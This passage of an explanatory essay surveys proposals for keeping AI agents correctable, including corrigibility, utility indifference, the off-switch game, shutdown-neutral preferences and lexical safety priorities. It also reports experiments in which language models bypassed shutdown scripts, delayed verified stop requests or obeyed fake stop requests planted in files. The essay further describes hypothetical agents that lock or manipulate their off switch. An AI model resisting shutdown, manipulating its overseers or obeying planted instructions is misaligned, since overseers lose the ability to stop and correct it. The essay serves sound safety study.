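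true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The square root is the most that error could have added to the proxy gain. For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy reward follows a normal distribution. With q = 10%, the proxy gain is about 1.75 and error accounts for at most 1.31 of it, so the true gain is at least 0.5. With q = 1%, the proxy gain is about 2.67, but error could account for up to 4.34, so the true reward might have fallen.

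*Correlated Proxies* tested this penalty in four settings, including the training of a language model, and found that it prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty. The penalty seems the most promising of the restraints on training described here, because it uses a measurable correlation to limit optimisation. But designers can measure the correlation only where they can judge true reward, and a sample of ordinary behaviour may contain none of the rare errors that matter most.

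### Who gains from a looser limit

If an impact penalty is part of an agent's objective, the agent has the same reason to keep the penalty as to keep the rest of the objective. It will look for harmful effects that the penalty misses, but it gains nothing by its own standard from deleting the penalty. A satisficer has no such reason to keep its restraint, and may replace itself with a maximiser if that plan meets its threshold.

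A quantilizer can also end up writing a program that searches for the highest score, because engineers often write such programs and a baseline drawn from their work would include them. If one baseline action in 1,000 creates such a program, a quantilizer with q = 1% may do so up to 10% of the time. The limit on expected harm still holds, but it is based on the harm these programs did when people of ordinary ability wrote them and ran them on ordinary computers. A baseline compiled before such programs became powerful would understate the risk.

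The owners have a plainer motive to loosen the restraint, since doing so usually gets them a higher score. Suppose a company reduces q from 1% to 0.1%. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average score of its chosen actions rises from about 2.7 standard deviations above the baseline to 3.4, while the limit on expected harm becomes ten times as high. That gain may not seem worth the risk. The gain is much larger if the chance of a score above x falls only in proportion to 1/x². In that case, the same change more than triples the average score, and a competitor that makes it could take most of the market.

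## Letting humans correct or switch off the agent

If limits on an agent's reach or effort fail, people need to stop the agent or change its objective. A maximiser usually has reason to prevent both, because either would lower its expected score. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Confinement is meant to make resistance impossible, but it leaves this incentive in place. Other proposals are meant to remove the incentive.

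Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the aim its name. An agent is *corrigible* if it does at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems that it builds.

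Designers could add a penalty to the objective for breaking each of these rules. Soares and colleagues reject this approach because an agent that still gains by deceiving people will look for methods that the definition of "deception" misses. They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

### Compensating the agent for being stopped

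Suppose the factory's system expects 200 points from normal operation, and its designers add a score for shutting down when someone presses a button. The system gains by keeping people away from the button if that score is 50, and by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the score is 500. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) nevertheless defends building AI that has the goal of being shut down. Such an AI would switch itself off if it escaped human control, and Goldstein considers the risk of manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

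*Utility indifference* sets the score for shutdown at exactly the level where the agent has no reason to care. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it with the example of a guard who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An ordinary AI would have reason to seize the detonator or control the guard. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's utility is

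- U_N, the normal objective, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), a shutdown objective plus compensation, if somebody does

where a is what the agent did beforehand and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

If the agent expects 200 points from running and 50 from shutting down, f adds 150 to the shutdown score, so the agent expects 200 either way. It therefore won't give up even one point to change the chance that somebody presses the button. Once the button is pressed, the agent can no longer affect f, so it maximises U_S by shutting down.

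Soares and colleagues found two serious defects in this scheme. First, the agent has no reason to keep other machines stoppable. Suppose it is writing software for a construction site, and making the cranes respond to the button would reduce normal output by one point. If nobody presses the button, the agent loses that point. If somebody does, the compensation cancels whatever the agent gained under U_S from making the cranes respond. It therefore programs the cranes not to respond to the button, however dangerous that is.

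The second defect is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin is about to fall, and the agent's normal objective gives 10 points for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent merely watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected score given no press is then 10, and the compensation guarantees the same 10 after a press, so the agent builds the arm. In a larger setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail.

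Soares and colleagues thought that reasoning differently about hypothetical events might fix the second defect. The first seemed harder to fix because it follows from the compensation itself. They also pointed out that "shut down" is difficult to define. An agent running a building site might endanger people if it dropped the controls immediately, but requiring it to dismantle what it has built first would keep it working for days.

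### Treating the off switch as information

An indifferent agent learns nothing from people wanting to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduces a game of the same name in which the agent has a reason to take their wishes into account. The agent is trying to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that is. It can take the action it has in mind at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human approve it or switch the agent off.

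Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If the human knows which, the agent's options are worth:

- Act at once: (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −10) = 4
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7

Deferring to the human is best because she stops exactly the actions that would be worse than not acting. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 10e. That is 6 at an error rate of 10%, but only 4 at 30%, which is no better than acting without asking.

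With these payoffs there is a simple rule for any agent that thinks its action is more likely good than bad. It should defer as long as the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. The table assumes that she errs 5% of the time:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
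| 100% | 10.0 | 9.5 |

An agent that is certain of its objective and of the value of its planned action has nothing to learn from the human. It loses nothing by deferring to a human who never makes mistakes, but any chance of a mistake gives it a reason to disable its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when people are imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

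The agent's incentive to let humans correct it or switch it off fades as it grows more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. Designers cannot solve this by keeping the agent very uncertain, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

Sometimes people should not be able to switch an agent off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, which should not give the child an off switch. For adults, they assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In one version of their formula, a person misjudges 27% of proposals that would gain or lose one point, but only about one in 22,000 of those that would gain or lose ten. This assumption is reasonable for choices people understand, but a plan to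 reorganise an economy may have enormous stakes and also be the kind people judge worst.

### When the human's answer may mislead

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent is guaranteed to always defer to humans only under strong assumptions. The agent must maximise expected utility, be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly on new evidence, and have perfect access to what people prefer.

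The third assumption is the easiest to doubt, because people mishear, lie and deceive themselves. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel, which he thinks is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, because it prevents the one booking in ten that she would dislike. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. If Rob were more confident that Alice would like the hotel, an even lower error rate would be enough to make asking the worse choice.

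Free information should never make a decision worse, but Neth explains that deferring does more than inform Rob, because it also removes his option to book anyway if Alice says "no". With an error rate of 2%, listening and then deciding is worth 40, the same as not asking, because Rob would book whatever Alice said.

The other two assumptions are also open to doubt. Perfect updating is computationally intractable, and an agent that assigns even a small probability to updating wrongly can rationally refuse free information. Designers might also want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and some decision rules that do this lead the agent to reject information that could mislead it.

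Rob is right to ignore an unreliable "no" if his initial beliefs about Alice are sensible. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, and Neth points out that they must now specify the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. His argument shows that uncertainty alone does not guarantee deference, though it does not show that failures to defer would be common. Even one failure could cause lasting harm if the action is irreversible.

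Unequal knowledge causes a similar problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the agent does, and finds that an agent helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown. For example, an engineer who has seen only an old report may want to stop work on a bridge, and an agent that knows the bridge is sound may ignore her. People would want this if the agent were right, but they cannot easily tell whether it is. The paper also finds that letting the human and the agent exchange a limited amount of information can even make the agent defer less often.

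### No preference about how long it runs

Elliott Thornley asks instead for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This agent need not learn anything from the button. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must give something up to do so.

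*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first theorem. Its six conditions include that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and cares about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button only because of the consequences. If an agent that meets all six conditions prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed over what it expects when it is, it will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed.

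Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between *trajectories*, or complete courses of events, of the same length. It prefers 20 paperclips to 10 in a one-day run, and 200 to 100 in a ten-day run, but it has no preference between a one-day run and a ten-day run.

Thornley needs the agent to have a preferential gap between long and short runs, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, rather than ordinary indifference. If an agent with transitive preferences were indifferent between making 100 paperclips in a long run and making either 10 or 20 in a short one, it would also be indifferent between making 10 and making 20 in a short run, so it would have no reason to do its job.

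To see why this could prevent resistance, suppose an agent will make 20 paperclips if someone stops it early and 200 if nobody does, with an even chance of each. By using resources worth 10 paperclips to make a lock for the button, it can raise its chance of a long run to 90%. A maximiser installs the lock because this raises its expected output from 110 paperclips to 172. Thornley's agent only compares runs of equal length. It declines the lock because it would make 10 paperclips instead of 20 in a short run, and 190 instead of 200 in a long one.

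Thorstad compares this to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he would rather have kept his money. The man forgets that paying his taxes makes jail less likely. In an agent, the same failure to consider how its choices affect how long it runs is the safety feature.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents in this way in 2026. Each agent moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the run longer. The training reduced the reward for run lengths that the agent had already chosen often. The researchers measured two things:

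- *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, judged against the best possible result for a run of the same length.
- *Neutrality* is how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit and a 90–10 split scores 0.47.

Thorstad reports that the agents came close to the best possible score on both measures, but objects that a neutral agent can collect far fewer coins than an ordinary one. Suppose a short run allows one coin and a long run allows 100. An ordinary agent always extends the run and gets 100, while a neutral one extends it half the time and averages 50.5. Both have perfect Usefulness, because the measure doesn't compare short runs with long ones. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

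Some of this drawback comes from the safety feature itself, since designers want an agent that won't give anything up to stay switched on. But an agent that doesn't care how long it runs may also neglect repairs that would keep it working. Even an agent that lets people switch it off will still ruin the river unless somebody does so. The experiments also don't show whether the pattern would hold for an agent with messier tasks than collecting coins.

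### What current models do when told to stop

Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem describes the case people fear. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once people ask, because the request signals danger or because it cares about respecting their wishes. This objection is reasonable for an agent that gives people's wishes some weight, but a maximiser whose objective omits those wishes would use the request only to predict what people will do next.

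Evidence from language models does not fully fit either view. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a set of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all now superseded, bypassed the script in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, so much of it may have come from unclear instructions.

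In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models by inserting stop requests into records of coding work. Each model could check whether a request carried the signature of its trusted operator. Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest individual rate, 11.7% on one set.

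The doubts about signals that Neth described appeared here too. On that set of tasks, the most common reason models gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate of carrying on rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files models had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 fake requests and Qwen obeyed none, so readiness to stop can also be a weakness.

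On records of real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then asked for a delay because its completed fix was "unsubmitted". This resembles, on a very small scale, the incentive the theory describes, but the test recorded replies to messages and gave the models no off switch to sabotage.

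### Safety as a strict priority

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi argues in a paper for the January 2026 meeting of AAAI, an AI conference, that designers should stop combining safety and performance in a single unrestricted score. Whatever penalty they choose for disabling the off switch, some task might be worth more. He gives the agent five separate objectives in a fixed order of priority:

1. Defer to people.
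2. Preserve the off switch.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off later options.
5. Do the task.

Each objective has an upper and a lower limit, so designers can weight the objectives so that no gain on a lower priority outweighs a loss on a higher one. If the task can earn at most 100 points and disabling the switch loses 1,000, no success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent is corrigible, over many steps and even when people are irrational or know less than the agent does. Agents that it builds are also corrigible, which addresses the main defect of utility indifference.

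In an uncertain world, an agent that ranks safety strictly above its task may never start the task, because it may always be able to make the off switch slightly safer. Nayebi avoids this by using the four safety objectives to test only the agent's next step, which does not require long-range forecasts. For instance, waiting for approval satisfies the first objective.

The proof applies to an agent that already has these objectives, and developers would still have to train one. Nayebi calculates that errors in learning or planning raise the chance of failure linearly rather than exponentially, but it is an open question whether that chance would be acceptable in a real system. He also proves that no general procedure can establish that an arbitrary, possibly hacked, agent will stay safe forever, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

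His reason for aiming at corrigibility comes from a companion paper on how much communication alignment requires. In its model, N parties, human or artificial, exchange messages until they roughly agree on M objectives. In the worst case the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

where ε is how much disagreement they can tolerate. This holds even if all of them are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Twice as many values require twice as many bits, and twice as many parties four times as many. Under further assumptions the cost also grows with the number of distinguishable states of the world, and for agents with limited computing power it can grow exponentially with that number.

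Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable, but that aligning it with five objectives is manageable. The first claim is open to the same reply as the calculations of Marklund and colleagues, that training on human text may supply much of the needed information about human values with little extra effort. The second depends on how much the five objectives leave out. None of them mentions rivers, or even human survival. Nayebi says the fourth would rule out killing everyone, because that would eliminate so many later options. A person would have to notice less dramatic omissions when the agent asks for approval.

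### Objectives that stay open to revision

The off-switch game is a small case of an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and an agent share one payoff, the human's utility, but only the human knows it at the start. The agent learns about it from her actions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats Thornley's version of the shutdown problem as another special case of an assistance game.

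Suppose the factory's planner works this way and estimates that the harm to people from losing the river is equally likely to be 0 or 150 points. Plan B, with an expected output of 200, is then worth 125 on average, more than plan A's 100. When the townspeople protest, the planner raises the probability of the greater harm to 90%. Plan B is now worth 65 on average, so the planner switches to plan A. It would have done better to ask first, because a reliable answer would have let it choose plan B if the river did not matter and plan A if it did, which is worth 150 on average.

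People can also revise the objective themselves. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* lets them look at the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. The proxy still covers only some of what they value, but they can change which attributes it covers. True utility is then certain to keep rising if the following conditions hold:

- The agent is efficient, meaning that it cuts an omitted attribute only as far as this helps the proxy. Without this condition, it might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.
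- The proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, which are those that bring people the most utility per unit of resources.
- The agent changes the world slowly compared with how often people check.
- It does not obstruct the updates.

In the content-recommendation example, the most sensitive attributes are those with the lowest levels. Revenue and engagement quality start at 2, while diversity and well-being start at 6, so the first proxy should cover revenue and quality. If the agent takes equally from diversity and well-being once the spare resources are gone, all four attributes meet at 5. True utility is then at its maximum of 20, and people should stop the agent, because with a fixed proxy it would continue past this point.

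Revenue, quality and well-being converge at about 4.6, while diversity stays at 6, if the agent instead takes everything from well-being. True utility is about 19.9, but a proxy that can include only two attributes can no longer cover all the most sensitive ones, so the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people could still reach the best state by choosing the most and least sensitive attributes at each step, provided the agent held everything else constant.

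The condition on speed is hard to meet. People who check daily can stop the agent near the peak if it takes ten days to get from its starting point to the fixed proxy's end state, but if it takes ten minutes, they will find diversity and well-being at zero when they first check. People also have to recognise what they see, which OpenAI failed to do in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. They need to know only which attributes matter most at the moment, not the exact sensitivities, but they can easily misjudge the importance of something they have never measured.

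The last condition brings back the original problem. Between updates, the agent is still maximising its current proxy, so it has a reason to protect that proxy from change. Regularly revising the proxy therefore works only if the agent is already corrigible or too weak to resist.

### Which premise gives way

These proposals describe agents that differ from the one in the argument, so they don't refute the claim that maximising a fixed, incomplete objective sacrifices what the objective omits. Russell stated premise 3 in 2014 and helped to devise the off-switch game two years later. The two are consistent, because he treats the danger as a reason to build a different kind of agent.

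Utility indifference keeps the objective that omits some human values, but challenges premise 6 by trying to make shutdown a reliable way to restrain the agent. Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences, so it does not maximise expected utility, though it still looks for the best plan for each length of time it might run. Updating the proxy means the objective is no longer fixed, and this protects people only as far as they pay attention.

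Assistance games are harder to classify. The planner that changed its decision about the river was maximising whatever people value throughout, and the protest changed only its beliefs about what that was. Its objective is therefore fixed in the sense used here. The proposal is instead incompatible with premise 2, because the objective omits nothing if it really refers to everything people value.

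But designers still have to specify how the agent learns what people value, and they can get this wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who define the goal as people's inner satisfaction and leave the agent to discover what produces it. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists when people try to stop it from drugging them. It can use their protests as information about satisfaction, but it cannot learn from them that satisfaction was the wrong thing to measure.

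A gap in the agent's initial beliefs does the same damage. If the planner gives zero probability to the idea that people value the river for its own sake, no evidence can raise it. When the townspeople protest, the planner will explain it some other way, for example as a demand for higher wages.
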